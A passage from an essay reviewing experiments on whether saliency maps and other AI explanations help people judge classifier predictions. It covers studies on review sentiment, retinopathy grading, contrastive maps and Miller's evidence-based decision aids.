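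They therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from law-school admission tests. People and AI together did better than either alone on every task. However, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. They raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

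In a pilot study with beer reviews, one group of fifty people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, a second group of fifty also saw the words that supported the predicted sentiment, and a third group of fifty saw the words for both sentiments in different colours. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy. Explaining only the predicted class made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Explaining both classes reduced this effect, probably because it drew attention to words that people would otherwise have skipped, but overall accuracy was lower than when only one class was explained.

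With only two classes, a signed map of the predicted class would have shown everything in the second explanation. The difference came from showing the evidence against the recommendation. With many classes, an explanation of the runner-up could contain information that the explanation of the winner doesn't, but the pilot can't show whether people would benefit from it.

Experts have had better results than online workers, at least in one medical task. In 2019, Rory Sayres and colleagues gave eye doctors a model's predictions for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, along with heat maps from integrated gradients. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, the doctors graded images more accurately with both the predictions and the heat maps than with the predictions only or no assistance. They were slower at first but sped up with practice. For patients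 without the disease, though, the assistance made the doctors less accurate. A rescaled heat map always highlights something, which may have encouraged them to see signs of disease in healthy eyes.

### Are these the right tests?

One reply from defenders of attributions is that most of the experiments showed people a single map for the predicted class, which leaves out what the true class and the contrast would add. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about automatic tests in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. They distinguish questions about one class ("why husky?") from comparisons ("why husky and not Shih Tzu?"), and questions about single classes from questions about groups ("why dog?"). They argue that standard tests only check whether a map answers the question about a single class.

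One of the four new measures tests contrastive maps. Given a map that explains why the classifier preferred class B to class A, the measure blacks out the highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and tracks the probability of A minus that of B. If the map is right, this difference should rise. For the duck photo, with "goose" as B, removing the grass raises the difference from −0.233 to +0.216. This is a better test of whether a map shows what decided between two classes, but it still doesn't involve people.

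The limited evidence on whether contrastive explanations help people is mixed. Contrastive maps helped students match maps with labels, but other students who saw contrastive explanations of GPT-2's wrong tokens guessed little better than chance. HIVE also weakens the reply, because its participants saw maps for four classes and still couldn't identify the correct one. However, those maps were separate, and none showed the differences between the classes.

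Another reply is that the models and methods are old. The experiments with people used image networks and small text models from before 2022, and heat maps of newer networks might be clearer. Clearer maps could help where blurriness was the problem, but they would not show people what the network had noticed about a fox's ear. Nor would they change the impossibility theorem, which applies to any sufficiently flexible network. Dembinsky and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and reached much the same conclusions about robustness as they did for an older convolutional network.

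The participants' lack of training is a more serious objection. Online workers who spend seven minutes on a task are poor substitutes for an engineer who knows the training data and has days to investigate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use and that domain experts would make better participants. An engineer can also hide a suspected region and run the classifier again, which none of the image experiments allowed. If each check takes only a few seconds, an explanation that is wrong half the time could still save the engineer work.

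### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more fundamental change in 2023. He argued that decision aids should show people the evidence for and against several possible answers and let them choose, instead of recommending one answer and explaining it. For the duck photo, a display based on log-odds might list the grass as evidence for goose over duck, and the green head as evidence for duck over goose. Because the aid would not recommend an answer, its explanation could not make people too ready to accept a wrong recommendation.

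Two of the experiments above test parts of the idea. HIVE gave people four options, each with an explanation, and no recommendation. When the model was wrong, people chose the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing. But HIVE didn't show them class names or list the evidence against each option. The pilot by Bansal and colleagues showed evidence on both sides, and people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than with a one-sided explanation, but they could still see the AI's recommendation.

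Bansal and colleagues also tried a compromise in their main study. The AI explained only its predicted class when it was confident, and explained the alternative too when it was unsure. People's agreement with the AI seemed to shift in the right direction, but the joint decisions of people and AI were not significantly more accurate than with the other kinds of explanation.
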